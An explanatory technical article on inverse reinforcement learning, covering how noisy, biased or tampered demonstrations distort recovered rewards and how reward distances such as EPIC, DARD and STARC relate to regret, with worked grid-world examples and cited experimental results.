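# Can rewards recovered from noisy demonstrations be trusted to train agents?

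## What reward recovery is and how demonstrations go wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. A good reward function is hard to write for driving and for most tasks that involve other people, but many people can do these tasks and are easy to find. IRL takes recordings of them doing the task, called demonstrations, and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour.

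A developer who has such a reward must decide whether to train a new agent on it. The agent will pursue whatever the reward scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. Real demonstrations contain slips, habits and faulty records, and a reward can explain the demonstrations well and still lead a new agent to behave in ways the demonstrators never wanted.

### A task on a small grid

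Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. IRL usually takes everything except the reward function as known.

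One example is the five-by-five grid in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Perdikis, 2023). The agent starts in one corner, moves up, down, left or right, and finishes in the opposite corner. The discount factor γ is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that entering the final corner earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place.

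A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a route is its total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The shortest routes across the grid take eight moves, so the single reward is multiplied by 0.9⁷, which gives a return of about 0.478. A route with one step back takes ten moves and has a return of about 0.387.

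Regret is the true reward that a developer loses by optimising the recovered reward instead of the true one. If the recovered reward leads the new agent to take the ten-move route, regret is 0.478 − 0.387, or about 0.091. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) scored their method on the same idea, which they called policy loss.

The size of the numerical error in the reward does not determine regret. If the recovered reward gives 0.9 for the far corner instead of 1, the agent behaves exactly as before and regret is zero. Suppose instead that the recovered reward gives the correct value for the corner but also gives 0.1 for every move that ends in the starting cell. An agent that walks into the wall forever then collects 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, which is more than the 0.478 it would get by going to the far corner. The agent therefore never leaves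 the starting cell, and its regret is the full 0.478.

### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm receives routes and infers reward values from them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal.

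Less trivial cases are more worrying. In a small MDP described by Ramachandran and Amir, the best-looking policy keeps returning to one state. From there, the next move leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in the first state explains this behaviour, but so does a high reward in either of the other two, because the agent can reach them only through the first. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch noted in 2021 that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

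Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing about which policies are best, and neither does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewrites the reward for a move from s to s′ as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the grid, let Φ be minus the number of moves left to the final corner. From a cell four moves away, a step towards the corner then gets a reward of 1.3 and a step away gets −0.5, so the new reward looks nothing like a single prize at the end. But along any route the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting cell remains. Every route from the start therefore gains exactly 8, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding such a term always preserves the optimal policy,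 and that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the MDP. Subtracting one reward from another cell by cell is therefore a poor test of whether they agree, and researchers have built reward distances that ignore such terms.

### From demonstrations to a reward

To choose among the candidates, an IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a demonstrator's reward produces its actions. The oldest assumption is optimality: the demonstrator always takes a best action. A single wrong turn in the record then contradicts the true reward outright. Boltzmann rationality is more forgiving. It makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

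P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The temperature parameter β sets how reliable the demonstrator is: at zero all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best ones take over. (Some authors keep the word "temperature" for 1/β.) The model has a definite view of where people slip. With β = 10 on the grid, a good first move is only about 1.6 times as likely as a bump into the wall, because a wasted move at the start costs little. In a cell next to the final corner, the winning move is nearly seven times as likely as a step straight back.

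Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and on the grid each cell can have its own weight. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights. It works backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each cell to get the probability of each action there. It then works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to compute how often an agent would visit each cell. The algorithm raises the weights of cells that the demonstrators visited more often than this and lowers the weights of cells they visited less often. It repeats these steps until the two sets of visit frequencies match.

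Many distributions over paths would match them. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that favors no path more than the match requires, which gives the exponential rule. This model differs from the action-by-action model even without noise. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths connect two points, and two of the paths share their first stretch. Maximum entropy gives each path a third of the probability, while the action-by-action model gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each.

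If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and the features match, the fitted policy earns as much true reward as the demonstrated behaviour did, whatever the true weights are. This guarantees only that the policy does as well as the demonstrators did, including their errors. It also applies only to the fitted policy in the original environment, not to a new agent trained to maximise the recovered reward.

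In the first large application, Ziebart and colleagues also filtered the data before fitting any model. They tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and split the record into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. On held-out trips from the remainder, the predicted route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. The result supports using the method to predict fairly clean trips, but it is weaker evidence for training a new driver on the learned rewards.

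Later work mostly uses a refinement called maximum causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain why in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When moves have uncertain outcomes, maximising the entropy of whole paths favours risky actions just because their results are hard to predict. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. It models the demonstrator as pursuing reward plus a bonus for randomising, so an algorithm can treat poor actions as random mistakes.

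Bayesian IRL declines to pick a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any data, and update it with the Boltzmann model:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ exp(α · Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) · P(R).

The sum runs over every recorded state and action, and α has the same role as β. The prior can include knowledge of the task, for instance that most states have almost no reward and a few have a large one. Since nobody can compute the full distribution directly, their algorithm takes a random walk through possible rewards, moving more readily to those that explain the data better, and averages the rewards it visits. They proved that the best policy for this average reward also minimises expected policy loss.

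Bayesian IRL appeals to developers because they can treat a wide spread of plausible rewards as a warning. But this warning is only as reliable as the behavioural model. If the demonstrator does not act as the model assumes, more data can narrow the distribution around the wrong reward. The method is also difficult to scale. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that it had worked only in relatively simple environments.

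### How demonstrations go wrong

An error matters unless the behavioural model can absorb it, meaning that unlimited data containing the error would still lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this happens. The optimality model cannot absorb any error, but the Boltzmann model can absorb any departure from its formula as long as, in every state, the demonstrator takes each action with positive probability and the best actions most often.

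Random slips pass this test easily. Perdikis simulated them by replacing the intended move, with probability p at each step, with one of the four moves at random. With p = 0.4 and one best move in a cell, the demonstrator still makes that move 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. These slips are equally likely whatever the stakes, so the Boltzmann formula describes them badly, but the best move is still the most common, which is enough for the recovered reward to have the right optimal policies. If it must also rank the second-best and third-best policies correctly, the only mistake Skalse and Abate's theorem allows is a wrong value of β.

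Systematic bias is harder to deal with because it can make the wrong action the most likely one. Perdikis's version picks state-action pairs at random, resets their probabilities to one in four, and uses the same distorted policy for all 200 demonstrations. In some cells the best move is no longer clearly more likely than the others, and another 200 demonstrations would repeat the distortion. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on reward inference from biased people, describes a more realistic case, in which a short-sighted person on a grid looks no more than four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the far reward cannot be much better than the near one.

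The fit may not reveal the problem. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is exactly the Boltzmann policy for some reward. So if the reward function can take any form, a habit causes no misfit and appears in the recovered reward as a preference.

In other datasets most demonstrations are sound and a few are very bad, perhaps because nobody screened the contributors. The bad ones do less harm in cells that many sound demonstrations also visit than in rarely visited cells, where they may be the only evidence. Perdikis's bad demonstrators choose a wrong move half the time at each step, so even in rarely visited cells the right move remains the most common, and a Boltzmann model can in principle handle the errors. Contributors pursuing a different goal would be a harder problem, because their goal would determine the recovered reward in cells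 that only they visit. Pooling their demonstrations with the others also breaks Bayesian IRL's assumption that one demonstrator with one fixed policy produced all the data.

Sometimes the demonstrator acts correctly but the recording is wrong. A behavioural model describes how a reward leads to actions and doesn't account for sensor errors, so it treats an error in a recorded position as the demonstrator's choice. Small independent errors may average out, as a demonstrator's random slips can, but a constant offset in the sensor has the same effect as a bias in the demonstrator. The principled fix is to add a second model, of how true movements produce recorded ones. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, built one for a robot that must learn another robot's patrol route mainly by listening to it. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance,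 which gives a rough idea of where the patroller is and which way it is heading. Their method weights all possible routes by how well they explain the sound, fits a reward to the weighted set, and repeats. This can handle a lot of noise, provided the developer knows what kinds of errors the sensor makes.

Deliberate tampering is the worst case in principle. Someone who edits the demonstrations to change the recovered reward has no reason to make errors that cancel out, and can write trajectories that are rational for whatever goal they choose. As with habits, a Boltzmann model would fit these trajectories well. Protection has to come from outside the behavioural model, either from knowing where the data came from or from comparing it with trusted demonstrations.

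### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A developer could avoid much of this by skipping the reward and training a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, which is called behaviour cloning. It is simple and often works. Its main weakness, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), is covariate shift. Small errors carry the agent into states that the demonstrators never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. A reward gives the agent a way to plan in those states. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward the most "robust and transferable" representation of a task, because an agent can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes.

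That is also where a recovered reward is least reliable. Gleave and Toyer observe that rewards consistent with the same demonstrations may disagree only in states that no demonstration reached. If there is a wall in the middle of the grid, the recovered reward can assign any number to a step through it, since no demonstrator could take that step. The number does no harm until someone removes the wall. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that once the transitions or the discount rate change, none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee the right optimal policies, even when the demonstrator behaved exactly as the model assumes. Only a change of starting state is safe. However, Cao and colleagues showed that if demonstrators randomise in the maximum-entropy manner, their behaviour under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

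Developers may also want an agent that does the task better than the demonstrators did. An agent that only copies them can't be relied on to do this, but a stronger optimiser with a good reward might. If the reward is flawed, though, a stronger optimiser is more likely to find and exploit the flaw. On the grid, a clumsy agent might leave the starting cell before discovering that standing still earns reward, while a capable one would discover this and stay there.

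Finally, people can read a reward. Ziebart and colleagues expressed their taxi drivers' preferences in seconds, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment on a route, and a traffic engineer could object to such figures. But people can also misread a reward. Anyone shown the shaped reward from the grid, which gives a bonus for every step forward, would reasonably conclude that the demonstrators cared about each step, when they only wanted to reach the corner.

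## Measuring how far a recovered reward is from the true one

Researchers who test an IRL method in simulation usually choose the true reward and generate the demonstrations from it, so they can compare the recovered reward with the true one directly. The obvious way is to write each reward as a table with one number for every transition (a state, an action and the next state), then add up the squared differences between matching entries.

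*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the gap between two reward tables can be large when the rewards agree and small when they conflict. A reward R and its multiple 100R rank all policies identically, but the gap between their tables is 99 times the size of R itself. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R have almost the same table, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Potential shaping can also make the gap misleading, as the grid example showed.

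Comparing feature weights is no more reliable. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot that trades off path length against jerky movement, for a user who weights each at 0.5. Estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are as far from the truth as estimates of 0.6 and 0.4. Yet with one goal location, the first estimate reduces the user's reward by 0.08 and the second by 0.52. With another goal location, the first reduces it by 0.17 and the second doesn't reduce it at all. The paper also proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any nonzero angle between the estimated and true weights. In three robot tasks (navigation, driving and serving drinks), the similarity of the weights had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the share of the best possible reward that the robot collected.

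Training an agent on the recovered reward avoids this problem, but this tests the reward only in the setting where the agent trained. In the same experiments, the average correlation between the reward collected in one setting and in another was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. A good measure of the distance between rewards would ignore harmless differences and give some indication of problems in untested settings.

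### EPIC: removing shaping and scale

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first widely used distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two steps and doesn't require training any agents.

The first step puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

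C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters are the transition being scored. The capitals are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The average for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the constant that remains.

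The five-by-five grid from the previous section shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose that entering the far corner from any other cell earns 1, and that the agent then stays there and earns nothing more. Take a step from a cell four moves away from the corner to a cell three moves away. The plain reward for this step is 0 and the shaped reward is 1.3. With uniform random draws, the canonical form of the plain reward is

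0 + 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.04 − 0.9 × 0.0384 ≈ −0.039,

and the canonical form of the shaped reward is

1.3 + 0.9 × (−0.56) − 0.44 − 0.9 × 0.4384 ≈ −0.039.

The second step measures how well the two canonical rewards agree over a sample of transitions. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, the EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance runs from 0 to 1. R and 100R have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, while 0.001R and −0.001R have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, a useful reference point for the experimental results.

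The sample comes from what Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, which the researcher chooses. The sample might consist of transitions from an agent that acts at random. A state that appears in none of the random draws has no effect on the distance, whatever its reward.

EPIC does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it can distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards on a three-by-three grid that have the same best route if the agent never slips. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile, because the detour reduces the agent's reward by 1 and a fall off the "cliff" reduces it by 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whereas training agents on a grid without slipping would suggest that they are equivalent.

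### What the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. In a finite environment,

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ).

The norm ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. It is an average, so it doesn't grow just because the table has more entries. K measures how much the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions agents make. At every time step, the best policy for either reward must make each transition at most K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution.

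The other terms come from the proof. At any one step, the gap between what a policy earns under the two rewards is at most K times the average gap over the coverage distribution. Summing over the steps with discounting gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The proof uses this bound twice, which gives a factor of 2. Converting the EPIC distance into an average gap gives another factor of 2, and going back from the canonical reward to the original gives a factor of at most 4.

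On the grid there are 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 transitions, if impossible jumps between distant cells count. Under uniform coverage each has a probability of 1/2,500. An agent that always makes the same first move makes it with probability 1, so K is 2,500. With a discount rate of 0.9, the bound becomes

regret ≤ 16 × 2,500 × ‖R‖ × D / 0.1 = 400,000 × ‖R‖ × D.

Of the 2,500 entries in the true reward, 96 are 1 and the rest are 0, so the norm is √(96/2,500), or about 0.196. This makes the regret at most about 78,000 times the distance. But the agent can earn at most 0.478 on this grid, so it cannot lose more than that, and the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.000006.

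Loose constants are only part of the problem, because a small EPIC distance can also accompany a large loss. The previous section described a recovered reward that also gives 0.1 for every move ending in the starting cell, so the agent never leaves and loses the full 0.478. Under uniform coverage, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one is only about 0.053. The error is small and affects only one cell in 25, so it barely lowers the correlation, but the agent can collect the extra 0.1 at every step.

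A narrower coverage distribution tightens the bound. Only 100 of the 2,500 transitions are possible on the grid, one for each cell and action, so covering just those uniformly would reduce K to 100. Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving out implausible transitions. But the canonical form still draws its states independently, and Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when its two steps use different distributions.

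The bound is also only an upper limit on regret, so a large distance does not imply high regret. No distance that ignores the environment could guarantee that it does. If every action led to a random state, for example, all policies would earn the same and regret would be zero for any pair of rewards.

### Whether EPIC predicts how trained agents do

Even with a loose guarantee, a distance could be a useful predictor. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a simulated task where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards: one by regression on the true reward values, one from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and two by adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and an imitating policy against each other. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distances fail as predictors. It matches the true reward everywhere except near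 one spot far from the goal, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

They then trained new agents on each reward nine times, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, expert coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
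|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

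Among the learned rewards, the distance clearly separates the good from the bad, even in the changed maze. It also fell along with regret during training. Adversarial IRL failed even though its demonstrations came from an expert agent and contained no deliberate errors. The policies trained alongside the two failed rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so a developer who looked only at those policies would have missed the problem.

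The table is weaker evidence than it may seem that rewards closer to the true one train better agents. The four learned rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so almost any sensible measure would show a relationship. Within the good group, the reward from comparisons is about twice as far from the true reward as the one from regression, but its agents did better in the changed maze. Its distance under mixed coverage, 0.057, is also slightly larger than the 0.053 of the grid reward that leaves an agent standing in the starting cell, so a developer can't use a distance threshold from one task to judge rewards in another.

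Mirage shows how much the measured distance depends on coverage. An agent that acts at random seldom reaches the false goal and an expert almost never does, so under either coverage Mirage appears closer to the truth than any learned reward. Yet agents trained on it fail as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. Mixed coverage, which switches at random between expert and random actions, raises the distance to 0.397, because the expert actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones take it away from the goal. When Gleave and colleagues confined the sample to a tiny area that excluded the goal, even the ranking of the learned rewards was wrong. Regression, the best of them, had a distance of 0.705, while the worse adversarial reward had 0.558.

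EPIC's clearest advantage is speed. On a simpler task, a quick version took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons between rewards. Training agents on the five rewards involved would have taken over four hours, even with only three runs each. Gleave and colleagues also tried two other distances. One correlates the total returns of whole episodes, and it gave a distance of 0.56 between equivalent rewards because the starting position varied. The other searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards. It took 31 hours for one set of comparisons and still gave a distance of 0.58 between rewards whose distance should have been zero.

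### DARD: leaving out impossible moves

The canonical form in EPIC averages over jumps between arbitrary states. This does no harm when the reward is written by hand, but a learned reward has not been trained on such jumps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network will output a reward for that transition, but there is no reason to expect the value to be meaningful.

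Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. Its transformation looks almost the same as EPIC's:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now drawn from the states the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ from those it could reach from s′. Each reward is therefore measured against nearby alternatives, and the potentials still cancel. The second step is the same Pearson distance as before. The transformation still includes some impossible moves, because its last term pairs S′ with S″, which is drawn from s′ and may not be reachable from S′. On the grid, such a move can be a jump of three cells, which is much closer to a real move than a jump from corner to corner.

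Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances, EPIC and DARD, in a game where the agent must reach a goal while balls bounce around it, and on a simulated robot arm called Reacher. One of their rewards was correct for every possible move and random for impossible ones. Agents trained on it did as well as those trained on the true reward. In the ball game, with random coverage, its DARD distance from the true reward was 0, but its EPIC distance was 0.642, almost as large as that of an unrelated reward. Agents also did very well when trained on a reward learned by regression, which had a DARD distance of 0.028 and an EPIC distance of 0.690.

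On the robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. Agents trained on the regression reward earned 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 for the true reward, while agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned only 32.8. Yet under random coverage, the EPIC distance was 0.182 for the regression reward and 0.165 for the comparison reward. The DARD distances were 0.050 and 0.064, which is the right order but a small gap given how much the results differed. Under expert coverage, the regression reward's DARD distance was 0.184, nearly three times the comparison reward's distance under random coverage. So DARD can rank rewards within a single sample, but its values mean little by themselves.

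Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the environment changed the distances only slightly in most cases. A more serious problem arose in PointMaze. The agent moves so little at each step that neighbouring transitions have almost the same true reward, so DARD compares tiny differences that are mostly noise. A regression reward with an EPIC distance of 0.015 had a DARD distance of 0.195, which fell to 0.016 when Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long.

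DARD also depends on the environment, unlike EPIC. It ignores the value a recovered reward gives to walking through a wall, so it can't show what an agent would do if the wall were removed. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues constructed a small environment where DARD assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically, because its last term still includes impossible moves.

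### STARC: a distance tied to regret in both directions

Skalse and colleagues first asked when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Apart from positive scaling and potential shaping, the only changes that preserve the order are those that leave the expected reward of every action the same. Such a change can move reward between an action's possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for each. It can also alter the reward for impossible transitions, since they contribute nothing to the average.

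STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove all three kinds of difference:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)).

The function c puts a reward into a form that is unaffected by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes. It must be linear, and it may change a reward only in those two ways. Dividing by n, a measure of the reward's size, removes its scale (a reward that c reduces to zero stays at zero), and m measures the distance between the results. One choice of c needs only a fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and its expected return V from each state:

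c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment itself. The result measures how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. A developer can estimate the result wherever reinforcement learning is possible, because this requires only samples of what happens after each action.

Two theorems connect these distances to regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected true return of a policy and J₂(π) its expected return under the recovered reward. Suppose training replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that the recovered reward scores at least as highly. Then

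J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance, and the term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst true returns that any policy can get. The second theorem gives the opposite guarantee. For some pair of policies that fits this description, the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂), with L another positive constant. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

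This bound differs from EPIC's in ways that matter for training. It covers every pair of policies, including the half-trained ones that developers get in practice, while Gleave and colleagues proved their bound for optimal policies. It also measures the loss as a share of the range between the highest and lowest expected returns. EPIC's bound uses the norm of the reward, which a million points for an impossible jump could inflate on the grid, although no agent could earn more than 0.478. For the grid reward that keeps the agent in the starting cell, the loss is the whole range, so the first theorem requires a STARC distance of at least 1/U.

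To set a pass mark, a developer would need to know the values of U and L, not just that they exist. The standard is also strict, because a recovered reward that has the right best policy but misranks some mediocre ones has a positive STARC distance, even though a fully trained agent would lose no reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

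They compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They computed each measure's correlation with regret, this time considering only optimal policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, standard (L₂) norms | 0.856 |
| STARC, sums of absolute values (L₁) | 0.873 |

With the same choices for size and distance, the STARC form beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations. EPIC's correlation with regret depended heavily on those choices, falling from 0.778 to 0.052 with one alternative pair. Even a correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. The experiment also used only random rewards in small random environments, so it did not test whether the correlations hold for rewards recovered from flawed demonstrations, whose errors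 have more structure and are often concentrated where the demonstrators rarely went.

Estimation is harder in larger environments. On the Reacher arm, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the STARC distance from the true reward to four others. The estimate for a shaped version of the true reward was 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The four rewards are in the right order, but sampling noise pushes every estimate upwards, so a developer could mistake a good reward for a poor one.

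### A reference reward and the right transitions

All three distances compare two rewards, but nobody has the true reward outside a simulation. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human data and comparing recovered rewards with that. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the recovered reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the recovered reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Estimating the stand-in's distance from the true reward requires at least some reliable judgements about the true reward, from people or from an expensive measurement.

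They also suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest cluster, reasoning that different methods are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. This is risky with noisy demonstrations. If every method learns from drivers who share a bad habit, and none of them models the habit, they may all agree on a reward that includes it. The same applies to a stand-in trained on people who share the original demonstrators' habits.

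These distances also require good coverage of the environment's transitions. In a small environment, a researcher can compute a STARC distance exactly, over every transition, but in a large one all three distances depend on a sample. Developers are most likely to have only the demonstrations themselves, which resemble the expert coverage that gave Mirage a distance of 0.00005 from the true reward. Adding random actions helped in PointMaze because the false goal was close enough for an agent to reach by chance. In a larger environment, random actions may never reach a false goal.

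K in EPIC's bound has to account for both the best policy under the true reward and the best policy under the recovered one. Demonstrations give a fair idea of where the true reward's best policy goes. The recovered reward's best policy goes wherever that reward is highest, including places where it is high by mistake, and a developer may not know where those are until an agent has trained on that reward.

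## What mathematical analysis says about errors in demonstrations

To see how different errors affect a recovered reward, suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which ends the task, so there are no later rewards to consider. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference between the two rewards equals the log-odds of picking the better action, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of better picks to worse picks. If the demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Given enough of these choices, an algorithm will infer that the better action has a reward 2.20 higher.

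Now suppose a coin flip chooses the action in a random 40% of the demonstrator's steps. The better action's share falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, and the log-odds fall to 1.05. The inferred preference is less than half as strong, but it keeps its sign, so an agent trained on it still chooses the better action.

Problems start when an agent has to weigh one preference against another. In a second choice, the same demonstrator picks the better action only 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41. Coin flips reduce the rate to 56% and the log-odds to 0.24. The first preference therefore goes from being about 5.4 times as strong as the second to about 4.3 times as strong. Suppose a new agent can get either the better outcome of the first choice once or that of the second choice five times. The single outcome is worth more under the true reward (2.20 against 2.03), but the five outcomes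 are worth more under the recovered reward (1.21 against 1.05).

Even rare coin flips can greatly change the log-odds of nearly certain choices. If a demonstrator picks the better action 99.99% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 9.21. If 1% of steps become coin flips, they fall to 5.27, while the log-odds of a choice made 60% of the time barely change. The ratio between the two log-odds falls from about 23 to 13.

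A habit can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the demonstrator's true preference in the second choice is still 0.41, but a habit makes them take the worse action 60% of the time. The log-odds of taking the better action are then −0.41, so the algorithm infers that the worse action is better. More data narrows the estimate around this wrong value. After 100 choices, a 95% confidence interval for the preference runs from −0.81 to −0.01, and after 10,000 it runs from −0.45 to −0.37.

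More data helps when the behavioural model is correct. For deterministic environments, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error in the reward's parameters then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When the model is wrong, the estimate also converges, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it need not equal the agent's own reward.

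### Defining robustness

The theorem on best actions from the first section implies that the Boltzmann model is robust to the coin flips but not to the habit. It doesn't establish how large the error in the reward can be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies that question. It measures the error with a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

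In their framework, a behavioural model is a function f that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator follows some other function g. If the true reward is R*, the algorithm observes the policy g(R*) and returns a reward R that would produce the same policy under its own model, so that f(R) = g(R*). This assumes unlimited data. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

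1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The first and most important condition is that the recovered reward is always within ε of the true one. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is correct. The optimality model fails this condition for small ε. A finite environment has finitely many sets of best actions but infinitely many ways to rank policies, so some rewards must share the same best actions but rank other policies differently. The third condition ensures that the algorithm is never given behaviour that is impossible under its model. The fourth is that the model is misspecified.

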